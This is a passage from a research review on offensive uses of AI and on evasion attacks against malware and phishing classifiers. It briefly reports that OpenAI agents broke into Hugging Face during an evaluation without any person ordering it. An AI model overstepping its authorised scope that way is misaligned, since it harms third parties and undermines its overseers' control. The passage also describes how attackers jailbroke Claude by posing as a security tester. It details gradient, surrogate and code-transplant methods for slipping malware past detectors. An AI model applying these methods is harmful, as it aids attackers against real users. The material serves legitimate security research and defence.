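Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues (2024) produced the most systematic survey of these uses so far, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), as assistants were becoming common. They reviewed 95 research papers and 38 briefings from industry events such as Black Hat, a security conference. They also surveyed 549 people of varied backgrounds and consulted 12 experts. To compare sources as different as research papers and laypeople's answers, they assessed all the material by one set of criteria about the technology involved. The study covered harm to people as well as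 to systems, and they presented it in April 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

Schröer and colleagues found worrying uses that earlier surveys had overlooked. In a later article, they add that people had built most of the tools from scratch, as Golle did, and that many members of the public misunderstood what offensive AI is. The study's main strength is its breadth, but it relies on papers and conference talks, which record what somebody thought worth publishing and are a poor guide to what criminals do most often. A count of tools built from scratch also probably understates the use of AI assistants, because attackers who use them don't need to build anything.

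Expert opinion from the same period has become outdated faster. Mirsky and colleagues, whose survey of threats to organisations first appeared in July 2021, expected AI to help mainly with the early steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance and gaining a first foothold. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), they thought the technology was too immature for agents that could carry out attacks without human supervision.

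### Attacks that companies have observed

The results so far come from laboratories. Golle used a collection of photographs and the PassGAN group used passwords from old leaks, and neither broke into anybody's account. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from the companies that run the models, because they can see what their customers ask for.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the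 law firm Paul, Weiss. The group first jailbroke Anthropic's model, Claude, by posing as a security firm testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, but this figure doesn't show how far the group would have got without Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A Russian espionage group used AI to choose targets, register internet domains, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its human operators stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

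Criminals whom the company links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, mainly wanted login details. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left in it. In one break-in, the attackers used a single stolen developer token, a digital key that stands in for a password, to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

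Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical. It also studied a wider set of 832 banned accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of the account holders had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. That figure covers only people whom Anthropic caught and banned.

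The cases in OpenAI's reports look more mundane. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing methods. One was a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Most of the case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concern romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. All of these target people, and the attackers combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

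In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware in active use that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026, Google announced its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one that targets a flaw with no patch yet) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* states that the company's discovery of it may have prevented this. Google observed the exploit but inferred AI's role in developing it, and the damage it might have done is unknown.

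The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI already assists real attacks, but that results from controlled settings give only limited insight into what attackers can achieve. A model that finds flaws when it can read a program's source code may do much worse when it cannot.

In all these cases a person chose to attack. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during an evaluation, and no person had ordered the attack. The definition of offensive AI requires "deliberate" use, so it would exclude this case unless an agent's own pursuit of a goal counts as deliberate.

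### What a better detector would catch

Security classifiers help only with the steps of an attack that give them a file, message, web page or piece of traffic to examine. The Russian group's Windows malware gave them a file, because it had to run on the victim's computer. The group's agents checked whether security products detected the malware, and altered and rebuilt it until none did. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can develop them. A classifier that relied on features the agents could not easily change would slow them down. But some of the group's programs also blocked security updates, which could keep an improved classifier from reaching the victim's computer.

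The group mainly got into email accounts by abusing the provider's genuine sign-in process, which gave a detector less to examine. A classifier that inspected the sign-in page would correctly label it harmless, though a filter might still catch the message that led the victim there.

Criminals search published apps for keys on machines they control, so the victim can't notice anything until somebody uses a valid key. Password guessing against a stolen list is just as invisible, since the thief visits the website only once the password is known. An intrusion detector may flag what happens next, such as an account suddenly copying every customer record, but administrators sometimes have good reason to do the same. If attackers need only three hours to gain full control, an alert also has to reach somebody who can act on it quickly.

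A romance scam may contain nothing for a malware or intrusion detector to find. The victim believes friendly messages and sends money through a bank's normal payment system, though the bank may have a classifier that looks for unusual payments.

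## Evasion as a search for the cheapest change

An attacker can usually change a malicious file in many ways, and each change has a price. It may take work, slow the program down or break it altogether. Researchers therefore describe evasion as a search for the cheapest change that produces a file the detector accepts:

minimise *c*(*d*) subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) < *T* and *d* ∈ Φ(*x*).

In this formula, *x* is the list of feature values that represents the malicious input, and *d* is the change to those values. The function *f* gives the classifier's score, and *T* is its threshold. The set Φ(*x*) contains the changes the attacker can make to this input without ruining it, and *c*(*d*) is the cost of the change.

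Researchers often call an evasive change to malware "small" when it is easy for the attacker to make and doesn't harm the program's function. The word comes from work on images, where an altered photograph has to look the same to a person, so researchers measure how much the pixel values have changed. Users don't usually inspect a program's bytes before running it. An attacker may be able to add a megabyte of useless data without harming the malware, while one wrong byte elsewhere can stop it from running. With yes-or-no features, researchers usually just count the changed features, as if every change were equally hard to make.

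### A detector with six features

Suppose a linear detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in a program and flags any total of 2.5 or more.

| Feature | Weight | Present in the malware? |
|---|---|---|
| Autostart entry | +2.0 | Yes |
| Packed section | +1.5 | Yes |
| Network calls | +1.0 | Yes |
| Version information | −1.2 | No |
| Graphical library | −0.8 | No |
| Help file | −0.5 | No |

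The malware scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.5. If the attacker can only add features, the best two additions are version information and a graphical library, which lower the score to 4.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 2.5. The detector still flags the malware at that score, but adding a help file lowers it to 2.0, and the malware passes. If every addition counts equally, the smallest change that evades the detector is three additions.

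An attacker who can also remove features needs only two changes, but two changes can be worse for the attacker than three. Unpacking the program and adding version information gives 4.5 − 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.8, but the unpacked code may match a signature that the packing had hidden. Removing the autostart entry and adding a help file gives 2.0, but then the malware no longer starts with the computer.

Sometimes no permitted change evades the detector. If it flagged every program scoring 2.0 or more, even all three additions together would not be enough. However, it would then also flag a harmless program that starts automatically and has none of the other five features. A designer could instead forbid negative weights, so that additions never help the attacker, but this usually reduces accuracy.

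### Following the gradient

With three possible additions, an attacker can check every combination. A real detector may have hundreds of thousands of features, and its score may not be a simple sum. If the score varies smoothly, an attacker who knows the model can compute its gradient, which lists how fast the score rises or falls as each feature increases. The gradient of a linear detector is its list of weights, but the gradient of a nonlinear one differs from input to input, so the attacker has to recompute it after every change.

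In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to attack detectors of malicious PDF files. They limited how much a file could change and looked for the lowest detector score within that limit. They did not look for the smallest change that just passes, because a defender who adjusts the threshold slightly can stop a file that barely crosses it.

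The attack takes a short step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step exceeds the budget, the attack moves back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this process until the score stops falling. When features are whole numbers, such as keyword counts, it chooses the single change that most closely aligns with the gradient.

This search can get stuck. Where the detector saw few training examples, its score may be flat, so that the gradient points nowhere, or the search may end in a dip that is still above the threshold. Biggio and colleagues therefore minimised

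*F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − *λp*(*x*),

where *g* is the detector's score, *p* estimates how densely known harmless files cluster around *x*, and *λ* sets how much that counts. They called the added term mimicry, because it draws the malicious file towards the features of harmless ones. The route is often longer, so the file may need more changes, but it leads to a region where the detector is more likely to give low scores.

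The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, with the counts of about 100 keywords as features. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, so only additions were allowed, up to 50 keywords per file. Every detector was set to a false positive rate of 0.5%.

A linear support-vector machine almost always missed the malicious files after 5 to 10 keyword additions. Since its gradient never changes, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight. A nonlinear version of the same classifier resisted better. A neural network seemed much more robust still until the researchers included the mimicry term in the attack. Without that term, the search had barely moved, because the network's score was almost flat around most malicious files. That attack was unsuited to the network and made it look stronger than it was, as also happened with Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector.

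The error rates are rough estimates because each test set held only about 250 harmless files, so 0.5% of them is about one file. The main finding has held up better. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this line of work with the first evidence that attackers can evade nonlinear malware detectors.

### When a feature is either there or not

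An Android app either asks for access to the camera or doesn't, so an attacker cannot change that feature by a small step along the gradient. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted a gradient attack on image classifiers to yes-or-no features like this one. They trained their own neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps described by 545,333 such features.

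To keep the malware working, they only added features, and only in the manifest, the file where an app declares its components and requests permissions. Adding a line there doesn't change the app's code. They also added at most 20 features per app, compared with the average of 62 that malicious apps in the collection already have.

The attack uses the gradient to estimate how strongly each missing manifest feature would push the network towards classifying the app as harmless, and adds the feature with the largest effect. It then recomputes the gradient for the altered app and repeats until the network classifies it as harmless or the attack reaches the limit. These estimates are approximate because the gradient predicts the effect of a tiny increase, while adding a feature changes its value from 0 to 1.

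The attack got 35% of previously detected malware past the most resistant network, after an average of almost 18 additions, and 84% past the weakest, after 11 or 12. Grosse and colleagues found no clear link between a network's size and its resistance. The conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), gave 63% as the main result. Across all the altered apps, the attack used only 89 different manifest features.

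Grosse and colleagues' preferred design flagged about 3% of harmless apps, far too many for a commercial scanner. Raising the threshold to flag fewer would presumably have made evasion easier.

One of their side experiments shows how much the attack's success depends on which features an attacker can change. When they trained networks on manifest features alone, all of which the attacker may add, the success rate rose to as much as 99%.

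### Attacking without the model

Gradient attacks of this kind need the model's weights. An attacker without them has to rely on the detector's output. According to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), deployed detectors often return only a verdict, not a score.

The search is easy when the attacker can see the detector's score. In the six-feature example, the attacker could submit three versions of the malware, each with one addition, and receive the scores 3.3, 3.7 and 4.0. Subtracting the original score of 4.5 from each gives all three negative weights.

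If the attacker sees only verdicts, all three versions come back flagged, as does every version with two additions. An attacker who adds one feature at a time therefore sees no progress until the last addition succeeds. A quicker method is to start with all three additions, which pass, and then remove each one, restoring it before removing the next. The detector flags the malware after each removal, so the attacker learns in four queries that all three additions are needed. Real detectors have far more features, and the searches against Hotmail's filters took thousands of messages. That many queries may cost money or alert the defender.

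With a surrogate model, an attacker can do most of the work on their own computer. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 PDFs, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and labelled them by querying the target. Attacks prepared on these surrogates succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the target. The true labels worked about as well as the queried ones, because the target classified almost every file correctly. An attacker with a good collection of labelled files might therefore not have needed to query the target.

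### What makes an attack transfer

A surrogate helps only if the real detector responds to the same changes. Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate for the six-feature detector. Its positive weights match the detector's, but it gives −1.5 to the help file, −0.8 to the graphical library and −0.2 to version information. Adding a help file and a graphical library lowers the surrogate's score to 2.2, which passes, but the real detector scores the same file at 3.2 and flags it. If the attacker also adds version information, both models score the file at 2.0, and the attack transfers. Lowering the score well below the surrogate's threshold leaves room for errors in its weights.

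Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the general case. They measured success by the increase in the target's loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about an input. For a change of fixed length *ε*, small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, the increase is approximately

*ε* × (size of the target's gradient) × cos *θ*,

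where *θ* is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If they point the same way, cos *θ* is 1 and the attack does as much damage as one with full knowledge. At right angles it achieves nothing, however well it works on the surrogate.

The size of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to any attack. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, can keep the gradient small. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy spam filter had a large gradient because it put very large weights on a few words.

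Demontis and colleagues also looked at how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training set that the target doesn't share. They therefore expected strongly regularised models to make better surrogates than weakly regularised ones of the same type.

The experiments used handwritten digits and Android malware from DREBIN. Each app was represented by 5,000 features, and the attack could add up to 30 of them. More strongly regularised models were harder to attack and, on average, made better surrogates. For the digits, attacks transferred about as well from a surrogate trained on a fifth of the data as from one trained on all of it.

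Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool on images of digits but much more robust on Android apps. The attack on digits changed nearly every pixel and so affected every tree, while the attack on apps added only a few features, which seldom affected all the trees.

The attackers in these tests could not query the target, but they knew its features. According to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), surrogates in earlier malware research usually used the same features as the target, and knowing those features matters for an attack's success. Attacks developed on a surrogate with the wrong features would probably transfer much less well than the published figures suggest.

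The advice to choose a simple surrogate may not always hold. In *NetGuise* (2026), a system for disguising network traffic, the surrogate with the higher capacity (the ability to fit complicated patterns) transferred better to a range of unknown classifiers. This need not contradict Demontis and colleagues, who compared complexity only between models of the same type, while the NetGuise surrogates had different architectures. A simple model may also be too crude to imitate a complex target.

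A stronger attack on the surrogate isn't always better either. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports that attacks on malware detectors that did better with full knowledge of a model transferred worse. One plausible reason is that a thorough attack also exploits the surrogate's quirks. Overshooting the threshold helps only when the surrogate's weights point in roughly the same direction as the target's.

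Attackers can combine a surrogate with queries to the target. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. One sends the target finished samples from the surrogate. The other learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next change, on the surrogate and then applies it to the target. When the surrogate and target shared features but differed in architecture, the policy got 87.4% of the malware past the target within 20 queries, compared with 44.7% for the finished samples. The policy was ahead after about two queries.

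Defenders who test a detector with only one surrogate model may overestimate its robustness. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors for faked media. Adversarial examples transferred better between models that shared training data or the network they were built on, and a low success rate from one surrogate could hide weaknesses that another exposed.

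### The price of each feature

In the Android experiments, every added feature counted as equally difficult. That would be unrealistic for a phishing site, whose owner can edit the page in minutes but can't make a new domain a year old. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, March 2026) rates the difficulty of each change separately.

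They used a public collection of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, each scored −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). They trained a linear model (logistic regression) and three models that each combine many decision trees. The four models were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate on untouched test data.

Each change is scored by how long it takes the attacker. A score of one means the attacker can make the change within a day, and a score of four means it takes several weeks.

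| Kind of feature | Examples | Suspicious to neutral | Suspicious to legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where the links lead, state of the security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Partly tied to the domain | Length of registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, amount of traffic | 4 | 8 |

The weeks matter because phishing campaigns are short. Allagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the median campaign lasted less than 21 hours.

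The experiment searched for the cheapest evasion for each of 300 phishing sites that all four models detected. The search tried combinations of changes in order of total price and stopped at the first one the classifier accepted, so no cheaper evasion exists under these prices. The attacker could only move features towards "legitimate", and the search excluded combinations with a total price above 18.

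The median budget needed for evasion was 2 for all four models, from the least accurate to the most accurate. That is the amount needed to make one surface feature look fully legitimate. Against one of the tree-based models, a budget of 2 was enough for 78% of the sites, and a budget of 4 for 98%. Depending on the model, three features accounted for 82% to 96% of all changes. For that tree-based model, they were the link destinations, the certificate and the address to which the page's forms send their data.

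An exact search needs unlimited queries, so the researchers also tried a simpler search limited to 50. When the attacker had a budget of 2, the share of sites the detector still caught was at most 8 percentage points higher than with the exact search.

Allagan and colleagues also prove that if a given share of the detected sites can pass after one change at the lowest price, the price of evasion is no higher than that for at least that share of sites. This follows almost immediately from the premise, and it is weaker than their claim that no classifier can do better with the same features and prices. A different classifier might leave fewer sites within one lowest-priced change of acceptance. The agreement among their four models is good evidence only about models trained in the ordinary way, without attacked examples.

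Choosing features that are hard to change helped less than one might expect. The researchers trained models on eight features, mostly tied to infrastructure but including the certificate. The median stayed at 2, and nearly every evasion began with the certificate.

They then assumed that an attacker cannot make infrastructure look fully legitimate in the time available. The attacker now could not evade the tree-based models on 17% to 19% of the sites at any cost up to 18, mainly where the certificate already looked legitimate and could not be improved at low cost. On the remaining sites the median cost of evasion was still 2, and the attacker could still evade logistic regression on every site. With only eight features, accuracy on unmodified data also fell to between 87% and 90%.

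The collection dates from 2015 and lacks many signals that modern detectors use. The prices are judgements rather than measurements of what criminals spend. Doubling the price of surface changes doubled the median to 4, so the exact median means little, and the order of the prices matters more. Doubling the price of infrastructure changes did not change the median, because the cheapest evasions rarely used them.

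Making one feature harder to change helps only if the attacker has no easy substitute. In the six-feature malware example, the attacker needs all three additions, so making any one of them harder adds the same amount to the total effort of evasion. When Allagan and colleagues moved the certificate into the middle effort group, the median rose from 2 to 3 for a model with eight features. With all 30 features, it stayed at 2 because the attacker could change other easy features instead.

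## Malware that still works after it has been changed

Allagan and colleagues changed only the numbers that described each site and never built a phishing page. To carry out the attack, someone would have to build a real page that gives the detector those numbers and still steals passwords. With malware, the equivalent step is often the hardest part of the attack, and researchers have not always checked that they completed it.

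### From feature values back to a program

A detector computes a program's features by a fixed procedure, but that procedure can't be reversed to produce a program from a set of feature values. Different programs can share the same values, as the two messages about watches did, and some combinations are impossible for any program, such as a file size of zero and twelve imported functions.

Attacks on image classifiers largely avoid this problem because the attacker changes the pixels directly. Even when a network computes its own features from the pixels, the attacker can calculate a gradient for each pixel. Program code changes in discrete steps, so it usually has no such gradient. Researchers call this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem.

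Earlier researchers had dealt case by case with keeping modified malware working. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gave a general account, in which the attacker applies a sequence of transformations to the program itself, subject to four constraints, to bring its score below the detector's threshold.

The first is the set of available transformations, meaning the edits that the attacker can make automatically.

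The second constraint is preserved semantics, which means the program must still do what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint by a set of tests on which the original and the changed program must give the same results. A claim that malware still works therefore depends on how thorough those tests are.

Plausibility means that the changed file must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement. Plausibility matters less for malware that only an automatic scanner will examine.

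Finally, the attack needs robustness to preprocessing, meaning that it must survive any cleaning the defender does before classification. For example, many analysis tools remove code that can never run, so an attack that depends on such code fails if they find it. Pierazzi and colleagues raise this objection to Grosse and colleagues' attack, which adds lines to an app's manifest that a tool can detect and remove by looking for unused permissions.

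### Side-effect features

A transformation seldom changes only the feature that the attacker has in mind. A new call to the operating system needs valid parameters, and often other code that the call depends on. If *x* is the list of the malware's original features and *d* is the change the attacker wanted, the finished program has the features

*x* + *d* + *η*,

where *η* stands for the side-effect features, the extra changes that came with making a real program.

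The attacker did not choose *η* with the gradient in mind, so *η* can help or hinder the attack. The six-feature detector described earlier flags any score of 2.5 or more, and adding version information, a graphical library and a help file lowered the malware's score from 4.5 to 2.0. Suppose the library also adds code that writes to a shared folder, and the detector has a seventh feature for such code, with a weight of +0.7. The finished program scores 2.7 and the detector flags it, although the three planned additions alone would have avoided detection. If the library had instead added a licence text with a weight of −0.2, the library and the version information would have lowered the score to 2.3, and the attacker would not have needed the help file.

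The same addition can have different side effects in two different programs, so an attacker usually cannot calculate *η* exactly beforehand. One way to search is to use the gradient to choose a desirable change in the features, then look for an edit that comes close to it. Another is to edit the program at random, check how the score changes, and continue from the versions that did best.

### When a real attack exists

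Pierazzi and colleagues prove two conditions for an attack to exist. The necessary condition is that some permitted change to the features lowers the detector's score below its threshold. This is necessary because, if a working program evades the detector, the difference between its feature values and the original program's is such a change.

A defender who shows that no permitted change succeeds has therefore ruled out every real attack too, provided the permitted changes include side effects. If a defender of the six-feature detector forgot about licence texts, the proof would not cover every program the attacker can build.

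The sufficient condition is much stricter. It requires that a successful change to the features exists and that the attacker can make every permitted change exactly, without side effects. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Programs rarely meet it, though an attacker can restrict the search to features that can be edited separately. The lines in an Android manifest are close to being such features.

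Most malware falls between the two conditions. A list of features that would evade the detector exists, but nobody knows whether a working program can have those features until somebody builds one.

### PDF files

A malicious PDF typically exploits a flaw in the program that displays it. After any change, the file still has to open and trigger the same flaw.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov studied PDFrate, an online service that estimated the probability that a submitted PDF was malicious. Most earlier successful attacks had assumed that the attacker knew the whole model. Šrndić and Laskov instead asked what an attacker could find out about a deployed detector and how they could exploit it.

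In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) used a form of genetic programming that relies only on a detector's scores, without computing gradients. The method randomly adds and removes elements of a PDF, keeps the more promising variants, and changes those again. A variant succeeds only if the classifier accepts it and it keeps its malicious behaviour.

QData researchers attacked two PDF malware classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost, which were both more than 99% accurate on ordinary files. They started with 500 malicious PDFs and found an evasive variant of every one against both classifiers, according to their research group's page, *A Tool for Automatically Evading Classifiers for PDF Malware detection*.

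Xu and colleagues tested whether the variants still worked by opening them in a sandbox, a closed environment for running suspicious files, and checking for the malware's original network activity. This is good evidence that the exploit ran, although a file that contacted its server and then failed at a later step could have passed.

The attack also showed that one of the classifiers' most important features was whether a PDF contained font objects, which has nothing to do with whether it is harmful. An attacker can change such a feature with almost no effort, but an attack that depends on it may not last because defenders can remove the feature just as easily.

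The search by Xu and colleagues needed a score from the detector. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) used the same 500 PDFs but only the detector's verdict, accept or reject. Its method changes a file step by step, counting the steps until the detector accepts it and the steps until a separate tester reports that the malicious behaviour is gone. The method uses these two counts in place of a score, and a file is promising if the detector is likely to accept it before the changes destroy its malicious behaviour.

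### Windows programs

Windows loads a program using a header and a table that give the location of each section of code and data. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) left the header, table and sections unchanged and added bytes only after the original end of the file, where the program has no code to run.

The attack targeted MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes instead of features chosen by an expert. It also reads the added bytes, even though the program never uses them. MalConv first converts each byte into eight learned numbers. The gradient gives the direction in which these numbers should move, but only 256 points in that eight-dimensional space correspond to real bytes, so the attack picks a real byte that lies close to that direction. It does this for each added byte in turn and makes up to 20 passes.

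Adding 10,000 bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, let 60% of 200 malicious files evade detection. Adding the same number of random bytes had little effect. The network was much more sensitive to bytes near the beginning of a file, so changes there might have worked better, but they are also far more likely to break the program.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained their own copy of MalConv on only about 6,600 files and halved the length of its input. They acknowledge that both choices may have made evasion easier. The copy was also not a very good detector, catching about 85% of malware on average. Its average precision of 93% implies that it flagged roughly 15% of harmless files. A realistic threshold would flag fewer harmless files but would have made evasion easier still.

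They did not report running any of the altered programs. They argued that extra bytes at the end of a program cannot affect what it does. This is true of most programs, but one that checks its own length or reads data stored at its end could fail. A defender can also easily undo the attack by cutting off the unused bytes before the network reads the file.

### Transplanting code into Android apps

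Pierazzi and colleagues tested their account on Android. Their main target was the linear classifier DREBIN, which shares its name with the app dataset that Grosse and colleagues used. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that limits the weight of any single feature, so that an attacker has to change more features. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of both classifiers.

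The researchers collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and trained the classifiers on two thirds of them. They then picked the 500 features that most strongly pushed the classifiers towards a "harmless" label and looked for harmless apps that had them. They extracted the code responsible for the feature from each of these apps, along with the functions it calls and the statements that prepare the call. They put each piece of code into an almost empty app to measure its side effects, and discarded any piece that made an app look more malicious overall.

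To disguise a malicious app, the attack adds the pieces of code that most lower its estimated score, until the score falls below the threshold. It skips any piece that would add more than one new permission or require a permission Android lists as dangerous. The transplanted code must never run, since it could interfere with the malware. Pierazzi and colleagues put it behind a condition that is always false, but make this very hard for an analysis tool to detect, since a tool that detected it could remove the code as dead.

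The attack targeted the 5,330 malicious test apps that the ordinary classifier had caught and the 4,108 that Sec-SVM had caught. Every modified app that could be built evaded detection, and most transplants took less than 100 seconds.

The reported success rate of 100% leaves out the apps on which the transplanting software failed. When the goal was a score just below the threshold, the software worked on 89.5% of apps for the ordinary classifier and 80.4% for Sec-SVM. When the goal was a score more typical of harmless apps, these figures fell to 85% and 73.3%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype. Excluding them is fair when judging whether the attack works in principle, but an attacker using the same software would still have had those failures.

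The attack had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM. But a single piece of transplanted code adds many features, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM were about as large and complex as those that evaded the ordinary classifier. Judging by the number of changed features would therefore overestimate how much harder Sec-SVM made the attacker's work.

Pierazzi and colleagues relied mainly on the design of the attack to preserve the malware's function. Their only practical check was to install and start each changed app on an emulator (a simulated phone). They called this a smoke test and did not claim that it covered everything an app can do.

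### What a start-up test can miss

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They ran the original and the changed app on a real phone for four minutes each, using software to operate both in the same way, and recorded each app's calls to security-related system functions. A changed app passed if it did not crash, ran none of the injected code, and made every kind of call recorded for the original.

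They applied this test to the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, using its published code on 100 malicious apps. The code built only four apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, because the always-false condition was incompatible with the tool that inserted it. After they fixed this, all 100 apps could be built and installed, but none of the 50 they tried to run worked, because the transplanting software had copied in system classes that Android rejected.

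After a second repair, all 50 apps ran without crashing. Of these, 32 still behaved like the originals according to the study's results table, or 38 according to its text. In either case, a start-up test would have passed apps that had lost some of their behaviour.

The attack also had larger side effects than estimated. Against DREBIN, it changed about 21 features per app on average rather than the estimated 5, because the estimate left out the features that came with the copied system classes and other dependencies.

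This does not prove that the apps made in 2019 were broken, since Pierazzi and colleagues reported that theirs started successfully on an emulator. Scano and colleagues were also promoting a competing attack. But their criticism extends beyond one study, because they reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that none had been tested by comparing an app's behaviour before and after the change in this way.

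DroidBreaker, their own attack, makes small edits instead of transplanting whole pieces of code. It first discards every edit that prevents the app from being built. It then records which features each remaining edit adds or removes, so the search accounts for side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues had thought that calculating side effects in advance was generally infeasible, but simple text matching was enough for DREBIN's features. With other detectors, an attacker may only be able to estimate them.

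All 100 test apps evaded both classifiers, with an average of about six changed features. Of the 50 apps tested for function, 46 passed. Scano and colleagues traced two of the four failures to software that could not unpack and rebuild those apps even when they were unchanged, and the other two to the software that recorded the calls.

An attack's success rate can fall sharply when apps that no longer work are excluded. AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack that only queries the detector, got 84% of apps past DREBIN within 40 queries. Scano and colleagues tested 50 of the modified apps and found that only 28 still worked properly, so they estimated that 48% of apps would both evade DREBIN and work. This figure is approximate because it extends the result from a small sample to all the apps.

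On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, an average of 27% of the products flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the versions altered by DroidBreaker. Giving the original apps a new digital signature, with no other change, lowered the figure to 22%, so re-signing accounts for about a third of the drop.

The three older experiments differ in what their success rates count and in how far the researchers checked that the malware still worked.

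| | PDF | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study** | Xu and colleagues | Kolosnjaji and colleagues | Pierazzi and colleagues |
| **Main constraint** | The file must open and trigger the same flaw | A wrong byte can stop the program from loading | Added code must fit the app and never run |
| **Method** | Random changes, guided by the detector's score | Bytes added at the end, guided by the gradient | Code from harmless apps, guided by the gradient |
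| **Result** | All 500 files evaded both detectors | 60% of 200 files evaded | All completed apps evaded; 73% to 90% of transplants were completed |
| **Did it still work?** | Tested, by its network activity | Assumed from the method | Mostly assumed, with a start-up test |

### A large collection of altered Windows malware

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026), Košťál and Jureček released about 78,000 altered malicious Windows programs for other researchers to use. They made the programs with five existing generators, which alter malware automatically and test the result against a classifier.

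The generators make broadly similar changes. They add sections or unused imports, append content from harmless programs, remove signatures, and in some cases pack the file. They differ in how they choose among these changes. GAMMA uses a genetic algorithm. MAB-Malware and MalwareTotal use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward, and Pesidious combines this with a GAN. AMG can also use reinforcement learning, but Košťál and Jureček had it choose at random because its makers had found that random changes got past commercial products more often.

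The originals came from two collections, one sorted by malware family and the other by type, such as spyware. Košťál and Jureček ran MalwareTotal in two versions, which produced up to six altered versions of each original. They kept the one that usually did best against EMBER, a 2018 classifier that many researchers use as a benchmark. Of the files that EMBER had caught before, 98.35% in the first collection and 92.2% in the second now evaded it.

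These rates are better evidence about EMBER than about current detectors. EMBER had caught only 42.1% of the original malware in the first collection and 73.4% in the second. An attacker with only one of the generators would also do worse, because the published rates come from choosing the best of several attempts.

A newer version, EMBER2024, caught 97.6% of the originals in the first collection, and the generators had relatively little success against it. Košťál and Jureček found that none of the generators could evade more advanced classifiers within a reasonable time and file size. In the second collection, GAMMA's files were on average more than ten times as large as the originals.

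On VirusTotal, some antivirus products missed many of the altered files, but most of the ten leading products that Košťál and Jureček selected performed well. Generators trained against EMBER did worse than those trained against other classifiers. VirusTotal may run the products with different settings from those customers use, for example without analysis of a file's behaviour on the vendor's servers, so these results could understate the protection customers get.

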